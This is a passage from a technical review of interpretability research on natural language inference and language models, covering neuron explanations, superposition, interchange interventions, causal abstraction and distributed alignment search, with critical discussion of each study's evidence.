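In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with the highest scores. They checked whether each neuron stayed off when its description applied, and whether it turned on when the description didn't apply. For the first check, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that turned the neuron on, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the text fit the description.

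The neurons activated on only 64% of the text that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

These labels had looked good because the original scoring used just ten samples of text per neuron, the five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". The scoring will reveal the mistake only if one of the random samples contains "2001". If one sample in a thousand does, the chance of finding the mistake is about 0.5%.

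IoU penalises both kinds of failure, so the NLI formulas don't have this particular problem. It is also closely related to the combined score that Huang and colleagues use, called F1:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

The English labels had an average F1 of 0.56. Neuron 39, the "nobody" neuron, has an IoU of 0.465, which converts to an F1 of 0.63, while neuron 870's IoU of 0.123 converts to 0.22. The comparison isn't quite fair to the formulas, because Huang and colleagues chose text that fit the label or activated the neuron, and both kinds of text are much rarer in ordinary data.

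Formulas are also more precise than English labels. More than 30% of the English labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. But a precise formula can still be wrong, and ordinary SNLI pairs hardly test some of the clauses. For example, the formula for neuron 39 excludes premises that contain "hair". A proper test of that clause would check that the neuron stays off for dozens of new pairs with "nobody" in the hypothesis and "hair" in the premise.

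In their second test, which was causal, Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with the values those neurons have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals.

On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the most relevant labels worked no better than swapping random ones. Labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Swapping neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either, so the poor results were at least partly due to the labels. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure, still hundreds of them, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

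Single neurons in the layer that Mu and Andreas studied affect the output through their label weights, but it is uncertain whether a formula such as neuron 39's describes what the neuron detects.

### A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer, using the vector of the opening marker. They did this separately for four corpora, with about 625,000 sentences in total. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus, but not the same one:

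- In questions from the website Quora, it responded to people asking what a song means.
- In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, it responded to sentences about historical events that begin with a date.
- In novels, it responded to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

The Wikipedia passages came from the QNLI dataset, which served only as a source of sentences. BERT was not trained on NLI and did not compare sentence pairs.

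Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons, looked just as meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of sets of random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by where sentences lie in BERT's activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and sentences on similar topics lie close together. The ten sentences furthest in a given direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. However, for 1.9% of combinations of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four corpora as the activation rose. Within any single corpus, the figure was between 23% and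 30%. "Not" was among the words with the most neurons showing this pattern in all four corpora, at 77 of the 768.

SNLI is a single, narrow corpus, but the network that Mu and Andreas studied was only meant to handle SNLI, so a formula that fits captions may describe well enough what a neuron does there. The neuron may not have the same meaning in a telephone call or a government report. Scoring the existing formulas on MNLI, without refitting them, would be an easy way to test this. Formulas based on word overlap would probably transfer better than lists of words like "sleeping" and "couch".

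The formulas take into account every activation above zero, so they are less likely to mislead than labels based on a neuron's top ten sentences. The more interesting interpretations of the NLI neurons have weaker support. For instance, the evidence that neuron 257 detects near-copies with an added detail is three strongly activating pairs from one corpus.

Researchers could also use random directions as a control for the formulas, by running the same search on random weighted sums of the layer's 1,024 activations, with a cutoff that makes each sum "on" as often as a typical neuron. If the resulting formulas fit these sums as well as the original formulas fit the neurons, there would be little reason to treat the formulas as descriptions of individual neurons.

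### Do other methods choose the same neurons?

Mu and Andreas start with a neuron and look for a concept, while many other studies start with a concept and look for the neurons that best represent it. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways to find neurons for parts of speech, types of phrase and categories of word meaning in BERT, RoBERTa and a multilingual relative, XLM-R. One of the six ranks neurons by their IoU with a single concept.

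Nobody knows which neurons are the right ones for a concept, so Fan and colleagues scored each method by how well its top neurons matched those of other methods. For parts of speech in BERT, IoU scored 0.365, compared with 0.021 for a random choice and 0.532 for the best method, Probeless. Probeless takes a neuron's average activation on words that fit the concept and subtracts its average on the rest. IoU and Probeless both work directly from activations, but they shared at most 30% of their top neurons.

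Fan and colleagues suspect that IoU picks neurons that are above the threshold most of the time, whatever the word. This firing-rate problem again affects the results, and does more harm here than in fitting a formula because the method compares different neurons. A high IoU can support the claim that "nobody" describes neuron 39 better than other words do, but it is weaker evidence that neuron 39 represents "nobody" better than other neurons do.

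Methods can agree and still be wrong, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, because a few similar methods can outscore a better one by agreeing with each other. Two of the six methods are close variants of the same classifier and shared up to 64% of their top neurons. IoU's low score is a reason to check its choices with another method, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

### "Above zero" doesn't mean "on" in every model

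Counting a neuron as on when its activation is above zero suits a ReLU network, because the next layer can't distinguish one negative weighted sum from another. Newer language models mostly use smoother functions. One of these, SiLU, multiplies the weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the sum:

| Weighted sum | After ReLU | After SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
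| −1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.07 |

With SiLU, the last two rows still differ, so the neuron can pass on information even when its weighted sum is negative. Models such as Llama then multiply the result by a second weighted sum, which can also be negative, so the final sign depends on both sums.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use this information. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they selected the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer whose weighted sums departed furthest from a bell curve, and set only their negative sums to zero. The models became much worse at predicting text and at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. When the researchers did the same to other neurons, they had to change 20% to 50% of them to harm general prediction as much, and even then grammar hardly suffered.

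The errors included negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that usually need a negation or a similar context. Changing the selected neurons in just Llama's first four layers increased errors on these items by 20%. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses the similar function GELU, one neuron separated "for" from "the" by giving them different negative values. A method that counts only values above zero would record the neuron as off for both words.

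None of this affects Mu and Andreas's cutoff, since their layer has ReLU neurons. It would matter for a replication on BERT, which uses GELU. Fitting separate formulas to several ranges of activation, as La Rosa and colleagues did for images, would help if some ranges were negative.

### The case against single neurons

Even a perfectly accurate label may not be very useful if the neuron is the wrong unit to label. A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

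Early attempts to interpret language-model neurons were discouraging. A 2023 study rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. About 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in the OpenAI project.

Information about a concept also tends to be available from many neurons. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise parts of speech from 100 neurons in a BERT layer, and it reached 98% accuracy with the best selection and 92% with a random one. They warn that some of this accuracy reflects what the classifier itself learned, but it would still be odd to credit a concept to one neuron when 100 random neurons do nearly as well as the best selection.

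### The case for single neurons

Recent studies of larger models are more favourable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They estimated how much each neuron influenced the choice between "is" and "are", kept the most influential neurons, and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons, with the same neuron at different word positions counted separately, preserved the model's preference almost completely. Setting those 200 to their averages and keeping the rest nearly eliminated the preference.

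About as many sparse autoencoder features were needed as neurons. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured a layer's output, after another weighted sum had mixed its neurons together. Measuring each neuron before this step reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100.

Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron with a large effect. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling its activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they started from labels, whereas Arora and colleagues started from influence on the answer. The choice of model may also matter. A full explanation still involves many neurons. The one for the Dallas question had 257, from which Arora and colleagues hand-picked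 23 with meaningful descriptions.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the strongest claim for neurons. Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea of superposition, now thinks the standard examples of superposition were misread. The paper treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate "poles", so a neuron can have two jobs and still count as clean. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

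According to Cammarata, much of what looks like polysemanticity comes from neurons branching out during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, but it loosens what counts as "one job", and Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one draws the line and how many weak activations one includes.

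The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides firmer measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. English descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so this test has much the same weakness as the old GPT-4 scoring. A label like "days of the week" could score well even if the neuron ignored Thursdays. More impressively, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

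A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number a person would have to understand for each word rose about twentyfold.

### Judging a neuron by its output

Neurons look less polysemantic when researchers study what they add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one of the Gospels. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, although its activations alone make it seem polysemantic. In the paper's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts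 at once in about 1% or fewer of cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that the neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

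Similarly, some NLI neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the output. The words in neuron 70's formula have little in common with its strongest examples, which are about swimming, but the neuron consistently favours contradiction. The network has only three output labels, so it doesn't have to keep different signs of contradiction separate just before the output.

But for the same reason, this view reveals less about an NLI classifier than about a language model. A language model's neuron can promote any of thousands of words, so learning that one promotes "John" is informative. Nearly every neuron in the NLI layer will favour or oppose some label, whether it detects an annotation artefact or correctly works out the effect of "not".

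### Groups of neurons and rules tied to neurons

Another option is to keep the neurons but interpret them in groups. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find these groups with a form of matrix factorisation. They start with a table of activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and approximate it as the product of two smaller tables. One contains groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and the other records how strongly each input activates each group. Each group is easier to interpret because it comes with the inputs that activate it.

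These groups steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than features from sparse autoencoders did. They also beat a strong method that requires labelled examples and takes the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Related features often reused the same combinations of neurons. In the NLI network, a method like this might group neurons 70 and 98, which both respond to swimming, even though their formulas differ.

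*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) introduces MechaRule, a system that looks for the neurons behind a rule describing a model's behaviour. It switches off neuron activations in batches. If switching off a batch makes no difference, the system can discard the whole batch. Otherwise, it searches within the batch. With N candidates and k important ones, the number of tests grows roughly as k log(N/k) + k. For ten important activations among 100,000, that is on the order of 150 tests instead of 100,000. This works only if switching off an important activation still has a visible effect when many others are off too.

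In arithmetic and jailbreaking tasks, MechaRule found 97.0% of the activations with the largest effects, with 2.14% of the work needed to test each one. Switching them off eliminated at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers in the test. The search worked better when the examples followed a nearly accurate rule than when the rule was wrong, so its results provide some evidence about whether a rule is accurate.

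For NLI, a researcher could start with the rule that "not" reverses entailment between words and search for the neurons the model needs to apply it. But the search would also find neurons that only help detect the word "not", since the model can't apply the rule without them.

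## Swapping hidden states in fine-tuned encoders

To apply the rule that "not" reverses entailment, a model must first compute how two words are related. If one of its hidden vectors stores the result, replacing that vector with the one from another sentence pair should change the label predictably. Geiger and colleagues tested this on BERT in 2020 and found the predicted changes within a few groups of sentence pairs, but not in general. Later experiments got much cleaner results by swapping learned directions instead of whole vectors, but they also raised doubts about what a successful swap proves.

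### Extra training on negated sentences

These experiments use MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs that Geiger and colleagues made by hand from SNLI sentences. They used WordNet, a database of word relations, to replace a noun in each sentence with a more general or more specific noun that also occurs in SNLI. Each replacement gives two examples, because either sentence can be the premise. One is an entailment and the other is neutral. In 1,202 examples, "not" governs the replaced word, and the other 1,476 contain nothing that reverses entailment.

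BERT's fall from 94.4% to 2.2% on the negated examples was the most extreme, but three other models trained on SNLI also fell below chance. All four then received extra training on negated examples and took a test on 200 others, whose replaced words were new:

| Model | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", after extra training | SNLI before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9% → 65.9% |
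| BiLSTM | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 81.6% → 74.6% |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% → 56.9% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% → 90.5% |

The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored higher than BERT, so the test can't require much information about sentence structure. A model could even pass without detecting "not", by reversing the word relation every time, because the extra training contained only negated examples. The drops in SNLI accuracy suggest that the three simpler models may have learned a similar shortcut. BERT kept its SNLI accuracy, so it probably learned to reverse the relation only when necessary. However, the results table has no score for the examples without "not" after the extra training.

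The test also had only six new words, and two of them, "dog" and "building", account for 152 of the 200 examples. BERT's knowledge of how words are related came mostly from pretraining, since a BERT model without pretraining scored only 62.3%. Geiger and colleagues call the test weak evidence about a model's internal structure, so they then looked inside BERT.

### Reading the relation with probes

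Geiger and colleagues looked for the reversal procedure behind MoNLI. This algorithm stores the entailment relation between the two replaced words as a variable, *lexrel*, and reverses it if the sentence pair contains "not". They considered only 36 places where BERT might store *lexrel*, which were the vectors for the opening marker and the two replaced words in each of its 12 layers. They trained small probes to predict *lexrel* and the final label from each vector. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, since a probe that can learn those may be memorising examples.

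The probes could read *lexrel* everywhere except the opening marker's first two layers, and the final label everywhere except the marker's first four layers. This pattern might suggest that the marker receives the word relation in layers 3 and 4 and then uses it to compute the label.

But a probe can only show that the information is present. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden neuron computes i + j, another k, and a third i + j + k, but only the third has a nonzero weight to the output. A probe would read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, even though that neuron has no effect on the answer.

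### Swapping a vector

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses a vector. The researcher runs the model on a source example and saves the vector at some location. The researcher then runs the model on a base example, replaces the vector at that location with the saved one, and recomputes everything above it.

Take this base example, in which the more general word comes first and "not" makes the pair an entailment:

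- Premise: "The children are not holding plants"
- Hypothesis: "The children are not holding flowers"

Different sources then separate different ideas about what the swapped vector carries:

| Source | Source's label | Prediction if the vector carries the word relation | Prediction if it carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is walking a pug → A man is walking a dog | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment |
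| A man is walking a dog → A man is walking a pug | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral |
| A man is not walking a pug → A man is not walking a dog | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

The top row is the most informative because both the base and the source are entailments, yet the label should change to neutral. This is because the base's "not" now reverses a relation that runs from specific to general. If BERT doesn't use the vector, the prediction should stay at entailment in every row.

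In general, let i be the base, j the source and L the location. BERT behaves like the algorithm on a set of examples if, for every i and j in the set:

BERT's output on i, with the vector at L taken from j = the algorithm's output on i, with *lexrel* taken from j

Testing every ordered pair of MoNLI examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues first tested a random sample of pairs at each location. They chose the most promising location, the vector for the hypothesis word in layer 3, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair.

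They then looked for groups of examples in which every swap, in both directions, had the predicted result. The four largest they found contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the outcome of each swap were random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one in a hundred million.

That baseline is rather easy to beat. Swapping two examples with the same word relation should change nothing, so a vector with almost no influence on the output would succeed on all of those pairs. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by favouring examples from successful swaps that changed the output, and each of the four groups contains many such swaps. The result is therefore more than an artefact of the search, but it is weaker than the tiny probability suggests.

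### Why BERT only "partially" follows the rule

According to the paper's title, NLI models "partially embed" a theory of entailment and negation. "Partially" is an important qualification, because the four groups, which don't overlap, together cover 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI. The largest covers under 4%, and its word pairs include only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific words in the pairs). Geiger and colleagues take this concentration as a sign that the group reflects a coherent area of meaning.

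It also counts against a fully general rule at this location. If a variable records only which word is more general, it should be possible to swap it between any two examples, even if one is about dogs and the other about musical instruments. If swaps work only among related words, the vector probably also carries information about the words themselves. In layer 3, the vector for the hypothesis word must still carry a lot of information about that word, so a swap may replace the word along with the relation.

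The small groups don't prove that the rule is absent elsewhere. BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs, or spread it over several vectors. The greedy search may also have missed larger groups. Geiger and colleagues add that whole vectors may be too coarse and that future experiments may need to swap individual units.

### From one word pair to a tree of phrases

Solving MoNLI requires only one intermediate result. The 2021 study tested a harder case with MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI), a dataset of template-generated sentences. In MQNLI, the relation between two sentences depends on relations between their phrases, which in turn depend on relations between words. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, with optional adjectives, adverbs and negation, and both nouns have a quantifier ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"). For example, the dataset labels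 "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" as a contradiction.

The test relies on causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the result in some vector. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), copying that vector from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If every pair of inputs passes, the network uses the vector as the sum of the first two numbers.

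The algorithm for MQNLI is a tree. It compares "stale bread" in one sentence with "bread" in the other, then uses the result to compare the verb phrases, and so on up to the full sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested 14 of these intermediate relations, which hold between single words, noun phrases, verb phrases and larger units. For each relation and location, they ran a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group of examples in which all swaps worked.

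BERT had sizeable groups for almost all the relations, while the BiLSTM's groups were much smaller. This matches their accuracy on new examples, 88.5% for BERT and 46.3% for the BiLSTM, although both scored above 99% on the training data. The BiLSTM had apparently memorised its training examples without learning the phrase relations that would let it generalise.

The best location for swapping the relation between the two object noun phrases was in layer 4, above the adjective in the premise. Probes could detect this relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few. This strongly supports the complaint that probes find much more than a model uses.

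The training data limits what the study shows about learned composition, because it included labels for the phrases as well as the sentences, with 11 extra phrase pairs for every sentence pair. Without these, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%, about the same as a bag-of-words model's. BERT could learn the tree when it was given labels for its phrases, which is a weaker result than learning it from sentence labels alone.

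The swaps also tested one relation at a time, so they can show that BERT uses the relation between noun phrases to choose a label, but not that it first uses that relation to compute the relation between verb phrases. A group could count as consistent even if only one of its swaps was expected to change the label, which is a looser requirement than in the MoNLI experiments.

### Training a model to have the structure

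The same test can serve as a training objective. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose a location in the network in advance, swapped the vector there between examples during training, and adjusted the network until its output matched the algorithm's. If the error on all such swaps reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

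A small example shows why correct answers aren't enough. Their network computes "p AND q" from two hidden numbers:

- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q
- output: true if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network is right on all four inputs. But if h₁ and h₂ are supposed to carry p and q respectively, then replacing h₂ on input (1, 0) with its value from (0, 1) should make the output true. Instead, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the output is false. Six of the 32 possible swaps failed this way, and a single training step fixed them all.

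For MQNLI, BERT was trained to store the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects, in a hidden state above the premise's verb. When the relation was stored in layer 6 or later, the model's label accuracy and swap accuracy were both nearly 100%. Another BERT model, trained on extra sentence pairs made by exchanging verb phrases between examples, labelled the data perfectly but had very low swap accuracy.

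Two models with the same perfect accuracy can therefore differ greatly inside, so a model's internal structure can't be inferred from its accuracy. The low score doesn't prove that the second model lacked the relation, because nothing in its training encouraged BERT to store the relation at that location.

### Learning which directions to swap

All these swaps replaced whole vectors. This is a problem if one vector carries both the word relation and the negation, since a swap would then replace both. Swapping individual entries of the vector may not work either, because each entry may mix the two. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example, again for "p AND q":

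- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output: true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The base (0, 1) gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the output is false. Replacing p with 1 should make it true. But taking h₁ from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still too low. Now rotate the pair of numbers by 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

Swapping y₁ and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is true. The network stores p and q separately, along directions that each combine both hidden numbers.

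Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. If h is the vector from the base and s₁ and s₂ are the vectors from two sources, the new vector is:

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh + P₁Rs₁ + P₂Rs₂)

R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to one variable, such as the word relation, and P₂ keeps those assigned to another, such as negation. P₀ keeps the remaining coordinates, which still come from the base. R⁻¹ rotates the result back. Training adjusts R while the network stays frozen, so that the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

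The researcher still has to choose the location and the number of coordinates per variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns this number. Both versions require someone to propose an algorithm first, which is why *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where".

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to the opening marker's vector in a BERT model that labelled MoNLI perfectly. These are the shares of swaps that had the predicted result, with 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions for each variable:

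| What the algorithm stores | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Closest matching set of single entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation | 67% | 100% | 86% | 51% |
| Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Identity of the premise word | 88% | 96% | 88% | 50% |

The 100% for word relation and negation in layer 9 looks like the full algorithm, where the 2020 experiments had found only fragments. (The paper also reports a brute-force search over groups of entries, but those figures are identical to the ones in its table for another task, so they are probably a copying error.)

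Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation inside the 256 dimensions for the word relation, to test whether these could be split into a part for each word. They could, with 98% of swaps working as predicted. The dimensions that had seemed to encode the relation "the premise word entails the hypothesis word" apparently held a separate record of each word. BERT may compare the words only in a later step.

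This weakens the claim that BERT computes the relation and then reverses it, because a model could get a perfect swap score by storing the information needed to compute the relation instead of the relation itself. Some networks may still store a relation on its own. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, the same test failed to split the stored equality into the identities of the objects. That network had to combine two yes-or-no results in the same way as polarity agreement does, and it seemed to compute each result first.

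The perfect scores should also be treated with caution because they come from the same examples that trained the rotation, and because the two variables together take up two-thirds of the vector. A rotation learned with that much room might control the output in a way that has little to do with how the model normally works. Geiger and colleagues checked for this on networks with random weights. DAS couldn't raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs.

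### Word relations and monotonicity as separate features

Other experiments treat the two parts of the rule as separate features. One is the relation between the words, and the other is whether the context preserves or reverses entailment. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried deleting each feature from the vector that feeds the final classifier. They trained a linear probe to read the feature, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

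Their data, NLI-XY, contains contexts into which they inserted related and unrelated noun phrases. One of their models was a RoBERTa trained on MNLI and then on HELP, a dataset designed to teach this kind of inference. It started with an accuracy of 79.8%:

| Deleted feature | Probe accuracy before and after | Change in NLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6% → 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Upward or downward monotone context | 87.7% → 41.4% | −0.1 |
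| Both | 64.5% → 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The correct label | 78.1% → 40.6% | −1.6 |

Deleting the label itself (bottom row) made almost no difference, even though a classifier can't do without information about the label. The similarly small effects in the top three rows therefore don't show that the model uses neither feature. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the vectors store the same information many times over and that the procedure removed too few directions.

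The result is also odd because the paper describes the final classification layer as linear. A linear layer that still gets 78% of the labels right would itself be a probe that can read the label, yet the procedure was supposed to remove everything such a probe could use. Either the deletion was incomplete or the classifier isn't linear.

They then tried the opposite, deleting everything except the directions the probes had found. With the word-relation directions, NLI accuracy recovered quickly, nearly as quickly as with the label directions. With the monotonicity directions, it recovered only about as fast as with any other growing set of directions. The word relation's apparent advantage may partly reflect that it is more useful on its own. Unrelated words never produce an entailment in this dataset, so the relation alone determines some of the labels, whereas knowing only that the context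 reverses entailment determines none. Random directions were also an unreliable control, since as few as three sometimes did as well as the full vector.

A later study avoided hidden states and edited the sentences. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, measured how often a model's prediction changed when it should and when it shouldn't. For example, replacing "students" and "first-year students" with "people" and "women" keeps the relation between the words, so the prediction should stay the same. These are the results for changes to the words:

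| Model | Prediction changed when the label didn't | Prediction changed when the label did |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SNLI | 34% | 35% |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 34% | 61% |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI and HELP | 28% | 75% |

BERT was hardly more likely to change its prediction when it should than when it shouldn't. The larger RoBERTa responded much better to changes in word relations. Every model trained only on the large benchmarks mostly failed to change its prediction when the context changed, for example from one that preserves entailment to one that reverses it. For the MNLI-trained RoBERTa, a change of context that reversed the label had slightly less effect than one that didn't.

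Rozanova and colleagues conclude that models with strong benchmark scores rely too heavily on the relation between the words and ignore how negation affects it. BERT's 2.2% accuracy on negated MoNLI examples is consistent with this. Some of the contexts produce odd sentences, such as "All strawberries study English", which may have lowered the scores. Training on HELP made the models much more sensitive to context, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94% to 67% on MNLI (with neutral and contradiction merged into one label).

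### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

A swap along a learned direction can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is:

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The neuron h₁ also holds it but isn't connected to the output, while h₂ is connected but always zero.

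If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ sets h₁ + h₂ to its source value, 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ at 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The swap takes information from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and sends it through h₂, which is normally inactive.

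They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off as John gives something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Part of the signal it uses is which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal among the hidden neurons of one layer's feedforward network, and swapping along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. But swapping all of those neurons slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, swapping along the rest removed only 13.5% of the preference.

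Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information in a real network can easily vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction with a disconnected part may still be a correct description of how the model works. They also note that the GPT-2 swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the same signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

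In their reply, Wu and colleagues also try to show that the test for illusions rejects genuine explanations. Both sides accept h₃ as the genuine direction in the copying network. When Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, only 20% of the effect remains. But this calculation is flawed, because removing part of a direction shortens it and a swap is defined for directions of length one. Restoring the length brings back the full effect for both h₃ and the misleading direction. Both directions therefore fail the test without this correction and pass with it, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. This supports the reply's broader point that the test is unreliable, but not their example.

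Both sides found that a direction in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers, encodes which name came first. Swapping along this direction changed GPT-2's answer in 70–75% of cases. Makelov and colleagues think such directions are less prone to the problem than those inside a feedforward network.

This is somewhat reassuring for MoNLI, because its DAS experiments also used vectors passed between layers. But Wu and colleagues criticise another of Makelov's experiments for learning a direction from a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. They insist on separate test examples. The MoNLI scores came from many more examples, but these were still the training examples, so the scores don't meet that standard either. A swap can also leave a network with a vector that no real sentence would produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations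 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

### What the swaps imply about single neurons

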